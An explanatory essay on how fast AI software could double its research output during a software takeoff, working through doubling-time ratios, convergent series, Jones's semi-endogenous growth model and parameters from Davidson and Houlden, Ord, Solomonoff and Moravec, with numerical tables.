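# How long AI takes to double its cognitive output during a software takeoff, and how that time changes

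## Background: software takeoff and what it means to double AI cognitive output

A software takeoff is a period in which AI systems improve the software they run on while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Many researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. The AI systems do AI research by writing code, running experiments and looking for better ways to train their successors. When this research succeeds, the same chips can support more research, which can lead to further improvements. The speed of a takeoff depends on how long AI systems take to double their useful research output, and on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before.

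The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

### The feedback loop

AI progress has two broad sources, more computing power ("compute") and better AI software. Developers can get more compute by buying more or better chips. In this literature, AI software covers everything else: learning algorithms, neural network design, training data, fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in many steps.

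AI could in principle speed up both software and hardware progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025): AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The loops have very different delays: training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and they have direct access to their own workflows.

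Some of that automation has already happened. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close to that level.

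Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated researchers on its chips, and they find a change that halves the compute each of them needs. The company can now run 2,000 on the same chips. These 2,000 look for another halving, which is harder to find because the easy discoveries have already been made. The second doubling takes less time than the first if the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, and longer if they don't.

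The most detailed model of this process is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. In their model, software progress depends on research labour and compute for experiments. Labour grows as software improves, while compute stays constant. They regard holding compute constant as a conservative simplification, since a real company would probably keep adding chips.

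### What full automation means

The loop runs at full strength only once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. That threshold is vague, because a company could replace each person with one slightly better AI system, which would hardly change the amount of research it does, or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore define it as the point when 30 AI systems replace each researcher, with each system as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 30 × 30, or 900. The pace of progress rises much less, with a median guess of 8 times initially, because experiments still need compute and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

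Other estimates of the workforce start from the hardware. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives about 20 million researchers, and they allow a factor of ten either way.

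That calculation assumes that an expert-level system needs about as much compute to run as today's systems, but early expert-level systems may need more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, considers a case where early systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improvements reduced the thinking time needed.

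### Counting research in parallel copies

Cognitive output is the useful research work that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of compute, and it has no natural unit. Better software may let a company run more copies of a system, make each copy think faster, or make each copy a better researcher, and often it does some of each.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from an AI safety organisation, offers one guess at how better software increases AI labour. It measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of compute that older software would have needed to get the same result. The guess is that each tenfold rise in effective compute from better software yields 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the spread of human ability within a profession. Copies and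 speed multiply to 3.75 times as much labour. The gain in ability can't be included in that figure, because a standard deviation describes a person's place among other people and doesn't show how many ordinary researchers would match one excellent one.

"Twice as intelligent" means nothing until someone has chosen a scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that even people who agree on how to rank AI systems by intelligence may not agree on what numbers to give them. He uses the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' scores gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially.

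Davidson and Houlden measure software improvements in parallel copies. An improvement counts as one software doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would. Suppose a new training method gives the copies better judgement about which experiments to run, without changing their number or speed, and research goes 20 percent faster as a result. The method counts as one doubling if running twice as many copies would also have made research go 20 percent faster.

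Doubling cognitive output therefore need not double the pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why: two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of the same discovery is worth very little.

Some people who use the conversion also criticize it. Chan and colleagues call it "currently unclear" how a single measure should trade efficiency against capability, and note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Ord says that models which track only efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He still finds them useful as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought larger gains.

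### Where the three-month baseline comes from

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software, measured in these units, has recently doubled every three months. They divide that figure by the initial speed-up to get the doubling time at the start of a takeoff, so an error in the three-month figure affects every later date in the forecast.

The estimate of the doubling time starts with a measurement of past algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A similar analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI found a halving time of about 9 months.

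These figures cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Davidson and Houlden shorten the doubling time to 6 months to account for later gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. Eth and Davidson also choose 6 months, about midway between two estimates. They consider the first, 8 months, too slow because it omits post-training. The second comes from an informal analysis in which the cost of running equally good language models halved every 3.6 months. That rate is too fast because cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins also lowered the cost.

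The last step converts a 6-month doubling time for training efficiency into a 3-month doubling time for cognitive output. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a model as if it had twice the compute, and the new model is more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of parallel copies that extra capability is worth. They get about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They settle on 2, so cognitive output doubles twice in six months, or once every three.

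Only the 8-month figure is a measured trend, and the measurement is loose. There is good evidence that post-training helps, but the size of the correction for it is an estimate. The halving from 6 to 3 months is mostly a judgement about how much a smarter researcher is worth, and Davidson and Houlden call the translation speculative.

Someone who rejects that judgement can count only copies, which gives a slower baseline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It restricts the data to open models, to control for competition, and removes the effect of falling hardware prices. It finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months, two and a half times as long as the usual baseline.

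Newer estimates of training efficiency, however, suggest a shorter doubling time for software. Chan and colleagues use a training efficiency doubling time of about 4.5 months, taken from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement each year including post-training, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its 80 percent interval is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which corresponds to doubling times of twelve months to about two. If a doubling of training efficiency is still equivalent to two doublings of the number of copies, the central figures imply that software now doubles about every two months.

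Another reason for caution is that the effects of software and compute are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a training budget of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. Some of what looks like software progress therefore came from running the same idea on more hardware. That part of the progress would stop if hardware were fixed, so a baseline from years of growing compute may be too fast for a software takeoff.

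### Constant, shrinking and lengthening doubling times

The doubling time is the calendar time AI systems need for one software doubling. If cognitive output grows eightfold in six months, it has doubled three times, and the average doubling time is two months.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how doubling times can change. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two systems, which together write two papers a month. After the next doubling it can run four, and so on. Each doubling also requires more papers than the last, because ideas get harder to find. The table shows three versions of the model over four doublings.

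| Doubling time | Papers needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Stays constant | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Shrinks | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months |

In every row, the first doubling takes two months and research gets harder as output grows. The rows differ in how quickly the difficulty grows compared with the workforce, which doubles each time. This difference determines the doubling-time ratio, *q*, which is the next doubling time divided by the present one. It is 1.5 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 0.75 in the bottom row. When *q* is 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential, like money earning a fixed rate of interest.

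If the pattern in the bottom row continued forever, the doublings would come so quickly that infinitely many of them would finish within eight months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, meaning that output passes every finite level before a fixed date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

A singularity in this sense is a property of a model. Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes" that the quantity would really reach infinity, and says that modellers typically expect reality to depart from the equations before then. Software may reach effective limits on what it can get out of given hardware. Chan and colleagues add that any number of researchers would still have to solve some problems in sequence, and that physical hardware can only operate so fast.

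The models still have some use. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off, and a curve heading for a singularity could likewise fit the early part of a takeoff. Even if it fit for only a short time, it might cover a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the growth happens then. Ord suggests treating the date of the singularity the way physicists treat singularities in their theories, as a sign that some process missing from the equations must take over before then.

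## How a sequence of doubling times adds up

The toy model whose doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on reaches a singularity after eight months because its doubling times add up to eight months. More generally, a model has a singularity if its doubling times have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, AI systems complete only a finite number of doublings by any given date.

### When the ratio stays constant

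The simplest case is a doubling-time ratio, *q*, that never changes. If the first doubling takes a time *D*, the second takes *Dq*, the third *Dq*², and so on. Call the sum of the whole list *S*. Everything after the first doubling is a copy of the full list with each time multiplied by *q*, so *S* = *D* + *qS*, which rearranges to

*S* = *D*/(1 − *q*).

In the toy model, *D* is 2 months and *q* is 0.75, so the total time is 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months. The formula holds only when *q* is below 1. When *q* equals 1, every doubling adds another *D*, so the total grows without limit, and it grows faster still when *q* is above 1.

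The first *n* doublings take *D*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *q*). The table gives some results as multiples of the first doubling time. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

| Ratio *q* | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 100 |
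| 1 | 10 | 20 | infinite |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 33.1 | infinite |

The first doubling time, *D*, scales the total time but can't make an infinite total finite. A company that starts with a one-month doubling instead of a two-month one takes half as long in every row of the table. Whether the total is finite depends on *q*, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If there is a singularity, *q* also has a large effect on its date. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the singularity take ten times as long to arrive, although the first ten doublings take only about 50% longer.

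If the ratio *q* of each doubling time to the one before is constant and below 1, most of the doublings come very late, because each takes the same share of the time that remains. When *q* is 0.9, that share is a tenth, so the first seven doublings take slightly more than half of the total time, and the infinitely many after them take the rest.

### Solomonoff's four years

In the best-known example, the ratio is one half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The example goes back to Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and Ord retells it in a simplified form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems do the research instead, a doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes one year. Later doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The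 total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years. The improvements here are in hardware, but the arithmetic is the same for software.

Solomonoff's own version is less tidy. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he reasoned that once the AI research community was as large as the human one, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. He then wrote two equations. The size of the research community, *c*, counting people and machines together, grows at the rate *Rx*, where *R* is spending on AI and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. The percentage growth rate of *x* is in turn proportional to *c*. If *c* and *x* both start at 1, the two equations combine into

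d*c*/d*t* = *k*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*,

where *k* is about 0.173 a year, the value at which computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the community doesn't grow. When *c* is large, the *c*² term dominates. Doubling the community then quadruples its rate of growth, so the next doubling takes about half as long.

At *R* = 1, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community if prices stayed constant. Solomonoff calculated that *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years at that level of spending, after 11.11 years at a tenth of it, and after 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by about 17 years, but any positive budget still leads to one.

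Like Ord, he took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point is reached. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, but he considered it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the series of halving intervals to a 1996 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chalmers adds a variation in which each generation of machines is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years. In an email discussion, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback rather than a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified continuing the same doubling time forever.

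A ratio of one half also requires every doubling to take the same amount of research, but in the toy model each doubling takes more than the last.

### Why shrinking is not enough

In practice, the ratio between successive doubling times may not be constant. If it varies, the total time can grow without limit even though each doubling is quicker than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3, and the *n*th 12/*n*. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. The total is 12 months times the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … In this series, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, because it is more than two quarters. The four fractions from 1/5 to 1/8 also add up to more than 1/2, because none of them is smaller than 1/8. So do the next eight fractions, the next sixteen, and so on. Each group adds more than six months to the total,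 and there are infinitely many groups.

If the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n*² months, the first four take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. From the second term onwards, 1/*n*² is less than 1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*. These differences add up to 1, because everything after the initial 1 cancels, so the total is less than 12 × (1 + 1), or 24 months. The exact total is 12 × π²/6 months, which is about 19.7.

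In both sequences the ratio is below 1 at every step and rises towards 1. For 12/*n* the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and after many doublings the ratio falls short of 1 by about 1/*n*. For 12/*n*² they are 1/4, 4/9, 9/16 and so on, and the shortfall is about 2/*n*. That difference is enough to make the first sum infinite and the second finite. If the ratio always stays below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.95, the sum is finite.

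Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. If the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, AI cognitive output doubles for the tenth time after about three years and for the thousandth time after seven and a half, when it is about 10^301 times its starting level.

### Ord's condition for continuous growth

Growth models usually describe output with an equation instead of a list of doublings. Ord writes it in the general form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), which means that the speed at which AI capability *A* rises depends on its present level. At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these small times from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

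*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity.

The model has a singularity exactly when the growth rate stays positive and this integral converges to a finite value. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the growth rate fell to zero, *A* would stop rising. Splitting the integral at *A*<sub>0</sub>, 2*A*<sub>0</sub>, 4*A*<sub>0</sub> and so on makes each piece one doubling time, so the integral equals the sum of the doubling times.

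Economists usually choose a power of *A* for *f*(*A*). With *A*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and with *A*<sup>1.15</sup>, it takes about 0.9 times as long. Every power above 1 gives a constant ratio below 1 between successive doubling times, and therefore a singularity. In these models, all super-exponential growth (growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve) ends in a singularity.

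Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. Suppose *f*(*A*) is *A*·log(*A*). The percentage growth rate is log(*A*), which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the time to reach *A* is the integral of 1/(*A*·log(*A*)), which grows as log(log(*A*)). This also rises without limit, though very slowly, so *A* would take infinitely long to become infinite. The *n*th doubling time falls roughly as 1/*n*, as in the harmonic series. If the logarithm is squared, the doubling times fall roughly as 1/*n*² and there is a singularity.

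The next table lists several growth laws and the doubling times they produce. It omits constants, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.

| Growth law *f*(*A*) | Doubling times | Output at time *t* | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | constant | exp(*t*) | no |
| *A*·√log(*A*) | fall as 1/√*n* | exp(*t*²) | no |
| *A*·log(*A*) | fall as 1/*n* | exp(exp(*t*)) | no |
| *A*·log(*A*)² | fall as 1/*n*² | exp(1/(*t*\* − *t*)) | yes |
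| *A*<sup>1.15</sup> | constant ratio of 0.9 | 1/(*t*\* − *t*)<sup>6.7</sup> | yes |
| *A*² | constant ratio of 0.5 | 1/(*t*\* − *t*) | yes |

The second row matches Ord's example of what people tracking a takeoff might see, in which some key measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* grows as exp(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. The first doubling takes 3.7 months, the second 1.5, the tenth 0.6 and the hundredth 0.19. These times fall more slowly than 1/*n*, so their sum is infinite and there is no singularity, though someone who knew only the power-law models would take the first three months' growth for the approach to one.

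In a power-law model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the rate rose from 10 to 20 percent over one month, the time left would halve, from two months to one. A month later the rate would be infinite, instead of the 30 percent that a linear trend would give.

Ord thinks *A*·log(*A*) is a plausible growth law when the two factors have separate causes. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log(*A*), because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports a similar argument from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value for *n* users is *n*·log(*n*).

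Ord calls the gap between exponential growth and a singularity narrow, and says that duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of it. That seems right for continuous equations, which let every improvement feed back into research at once. But the gap is much wider in models where a round of improvement takes time.

### Moravec's threshold

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already looked for the exact border between exponential growth and a singularity in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first supposed that computers produce all new knowledge and that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. This gives a singularity, but he thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If computing power rises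 only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, there is still a singularity. The border had to lie between these two cases, where he had expected no singularity.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows how the time of a singularity depends on the exponent in a growth equation. Starting from *x* = 1 and growing according to d*x*/d*t* = *x*², *x* reaches infinity at time 1. Lowering the exponent to 1.1 moves the singularity to time 10, and lowering it to 1.01 moves it to time 100. The singularity disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

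Moravec then multiplied *x* by 1 + log(*x*), which grows more slowly than any power of *x*. This gave a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring the logarithmic factor brought the singularity back. Next he left that factor unsquared and multiplied by another, built from the logarithm of the logarithm. This gave a triple exponential, again with no singularity, but raising the new factor to a power slightly above 1 brought the singularity back. The pattern continues with each further layer of logarithms.

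For an infinite series of ever faster machines to take a finite total time, Ord states that the *n*th generation must be faster than the first by more than a factor of *n*·log(*n*)·log(log(*n*)) and so on. The same threshold applies to doubling times. Their sum is infinite if the *n*th doubling time falls as 1/*n* or 1/(*n*·log(*n*)), but finite if it falls as 1/*n*², which is well past the threshold.

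The choice of scale matters less for whether a quantity becomes infinite at some date than for whether its growth is exponential, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. If the underlying strength of chess programs became infinite, their Elo ratings would become infinite on the same date. Ord notes an exception for measures with an upper limit. A system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent, even though the reliability itself stays finite.

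### A slow start against a fast one

A path can start with a shorter doubling time and still fall behind if its ratio is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that Path A starts with a doubling time of 12 months and has a constant ratio of 0.9. Its doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so it reaches a singularity at month 120. Path B starts with a doubling time of one month and has a constant ratio of 1.05. Its doubling times keep getting longer, so their sum is infinite and it never reaches a singularity. The table shows the month in which each path completes a given number of doublings.

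| Doublings completed | Gain in output | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twofold | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 78.2 | 12.6 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 105.4 | 33.1 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 114.9 | 66.4 |
| 40 | about a trillionfold | 118.2 | 120.8 |
| 50 | about a quadrillionfold | 119.4 | 209.3 |

After one year, Path A has doubled once, while Path B has completed nine doublings, a gain of more than 500-fold. Path A's doublings are quicker from the 18th onwards, but its first 17 take 100 months, compared with 26 months for Path B. Path B has the higher output for the first 118 months, until Path A catches up at about the 40th doubling, less than two months before its singularity.

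A ceiling on software can therefore reverse the ranking. If software can improve at most a billionfold on the same hardware, and both paths run unchanged until they reach that ceiling, Path B reaches it in month 66 and Path A in month 115. With any ceiling below about a trillionfold, Path A never overtakes Path B. Without a ceiling, Path A would overtake Path B by month 120 however short Path B's first doubling was, because Path B would have completed only finitely many doublings by then.

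When Path A takes the lead depends on both its first doubling time and its ratio. If its first doubling took six months instead of 12, its singularity would come at month 60, and it would overtake Path B at the 28th doubling, when output has grown about 270 million-fold. Keeping the 12-month start but lowering the ratio to 0.8 would also put the singularity at month 60, and Path A would take the lead at the 29th doubling.

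### What a finite record can show

Whether the doubling times have a finite sum depends on how the sequence continues forever, and changing any finite number of them makes no difference. Someone who extrapolated from the first 20 doublings would therefore be wrong about both paths if the trends then changed. If Path A's doubling time stopped shrinking after the 20th doubling and stayed at 1.6 months, it would never reach a singularity. If Path B's ratio dropped from 1.05 to 0.9 at the same stage, it would reach a singularity in month 56, less than half the time Path A needs if its doubling time keeps shrinking.

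World population followed a singular curve for a very long time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 population estimates spanning nearly two thousand years, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the forecast doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then left before that date, as happens when each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

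The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The formula's good fit over many centuries did not guarantee that the pattern would last, and population left the curve decades before 2026. Sandberg dates the departure to 1970, while in Shendruk's comparison the formula holds until the 1990s.

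Measurement error makes it even harder to tell whether a singularity will occur when the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is close to 1. A constant ratio of 0.99 leads to a singularity and a ratio of 1 does not, but the first ten doublings take 9.6 times the initial doubling time in the first case and 10 times in the second. Estimates of how fast AI software doubles differ by far more than 4 percent.

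Ord still treats such measurements as evidence for a singularity if each percentage increase in *A* raises the speed of progress by a larger percentage, and as evidence against one if it raises the speed by a smaller percentage. He would also look at how this relationship has been changing and how far AI companies can shorten each round of improvement. But he argues that measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out unless researchers have strong grounds for assuming a particular growth law.

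## The research feedback loop that sets the next doubling time

The doubling-time ratio, *q*, depends on whether the growing AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Most recent work on software takeoffs compares the two using a model that economists developed for human researchers.

### Jones's model of research

In many early models of research-driven growth, a larger research workforce made the economy grow faster. The historical record didn't fit. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the model to match. In the version that Ord gives, technology *A* grows according to

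d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>,

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work, and *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If the number of researchers stays constant, this rate falls as technology improves. For the rate to stay steady, the number of researchers must keep growing, which it does in Jones's model because the population grows.

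In a software takeoff, better technology enlarges the workforce, so growth is no longer limited by the human population. As Ord points out, Solomonoff and Moravec had already included this feedback in their models of computer hardware. It can make an equation with diminishing returns produce a singularity.

### Deriving the ratio

Davidson and Houlden apply the model to AI software with three relationships:

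- Software *S* grows according to d*S*/d*t* = *aR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*S*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>, where *R* is research input and *a* is a constant.
- Research input combines AI labour *L* with compute for experiments *C*, so that *R* = *L*<sup>*α*</sup>*C*<sup>1 − *α*</sup>.
- Labour *L* is proportional to software *S*, and *C* stays constant.

If *λ* were 1, doubling the research input would double the progress. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the input produces only about 1.5 times the progress. The loss grows with team size. Leaving compute aside, a thousand researchers working in parallel would achieve only as much as one researcher working 63 times as fast.

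The exponent *α* is labour's share of research input, which is 0.5 in this model. Doubling labour without adding compute multiplies research input by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41. The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute, which is one of the most disputed assumptions in the model.

The parameter *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software divides its growth rate by 2<sup>*β*</sup> if research input stays the same. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a *β* of 0.25, so the same research effort produces about 16 percent slower growth after each doubling.

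Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies, so labour is proportional to software. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption in a version of the model without compute. The assumption is straightforward for improvements that make AI systems need less compute to run, but Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" for improvements that make them more capable.

The ratio follows in a few steps. Dividing the growth equation by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

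*g* = *aR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*S*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

Because compute is constant and labour is proportional to *S*, research input is proportional to *S*<sup>*α*</sup>. Substituting this for *R* gives

*g* = constant × *S*<sup>*λα* − *β*</sup>.

When *S* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>*λα* − *β*</sup>. The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2<sup>*β* − *λα*</sup>.

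The growth rate also changes during each doubling. But the rate at every point in the next doubling differs by this same factor from the rate at the matching point in the current one, so the ratio is exact.

With the median values, doubling the software doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or 1.23. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 0.84. Together, these effects speed up research by a factor of about 1.035, so the next doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the current one. Because the two effects are fairly large and almost cancel, a modest error in either could change whether doublings get quicker or slower.

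The test, as Redwood Research researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts it, is whether each doubling of AI labour takes more or less time than the one before. It takes less time if doubling the labour more than doubles the speed at which labour increases. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and its software improvements are adding 100 a day. When it has 2,000, it must be adding more than 200 a day for the doubling time to have fallen.

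### What *r*, *p* and *m* measure

Davidson and Houlden rewrite the ratio with two quantities that are easier to estimate. The parallel-labour exponent is *p* = *λα*, and the returns to software research are *r* = *λα*/*β*. The acceleration exponent, *m*, combines them:

*m* = *λα* − *β* = *p*(1 − 1/*r*), and *q* = 2<sup>−*m*</sup>.

The exponent *p* describes how the pace of progress responds to a sudden change in the workforce. If the number of parallel researchers doubles overnight, the pace rises by a factor of 2^*p*. With *p* at 0.3, that is a gain of 23 percent. If each researcher instead thought twice as fast, no extra work would be duplicated, and Davidson and Houlden would apply only *α*, for a gain of 41 percent.

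The exponent *m* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles each time software doubles. For a takeoff that accelerates, the rough median estimate of *r* is 2.5, which makes *m* equal to 0.18. Software then has to double five or six times for the pace of progress to double once.

The returns *r*, which equal *p*/*β*, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that once early progress has become negligible, *S*<sup>*β*</sup> rises in proportion to all the research done so far, after allowing for duplication. If research labour grows at a steady exponential rate and compute is constant, that total grows *p* times as fast as labour, so software grows *p*/*β* times as fast as labour. Cumulative labour grows at the same rate as labour, so software doubles *p*/*β* times for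 each doubling of cumulative labour.

This lets researchers estimate *r* before AI systems do the research, by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the human workforce. But steady growth depends only on the ratio of *p* to *β*, so it can't be used to find either value separately. A *p* of 0.3 with a *β* of 0.25 would produce the same history as a *p* of 1.2 with a *β* of 1. Past growth is therefore better evidence of whether doubling times will shrink than of how quickly they will shrink.

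In the toy model of papers and AI researchers, each software doubling requires 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as many papers as the one before. A factor of 1.5 gives an *r* of about 1.7, and a factor of 3 gives an *r* of about 0.63. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in this model, which amounts to setting *p* to 1.

### Three takeoffs with the same first doubling

The effect of *r* is easiest to see when every case has the same first doubling time. Dividing the three-month baseline by a median initial speed-up of 8 gives a first doubling time of 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The table uses this starting value with *p* at 0.3 and three values of *r*. Software has no ceiling in these cases, so *r* never falls.

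| Returns *r* | Exponent *m* | Ratio *q* | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | First 20 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.175 | 0.886 | 3.8 days | 1.1 days | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.966 | 8.4 days | 5.9 days | 5.5 months | 11.0 months |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.149 | 40 days | 159 days | 37.8 months | infinite |

The totals in the last column come from the formula for a constant ratio, *D*/(1 − *q*). When *r* is 2.4, *q* is 2<sup>−0.175</sup>, or 0.886, and the singularity arrives after 0.375/(1 − 0.886) = 3.3 months. When *r* is 1.2, *q* is much closer to 1, so the singularity takes 11 months.

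When *r* is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. Progress would still be faster than the baseline for about 18 months, because the first doubling is eight times as fast. When the doubling time returned to the baseline of three months, software would have doubled 15 times, a gain of about 33,000-fold. The same gain would take 45 months at the baseline pace.

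### What the parallel-labour exponent changes

If *r* stays the same, changing *p* can't turn shrinking doubling times into lengthening ones. In *m* = *p*(1 − 1/*r*), the exponent *p* is always positive, so *m* is positive exactly when *r* is above 1. Changing *p* affects only the size of *m*.

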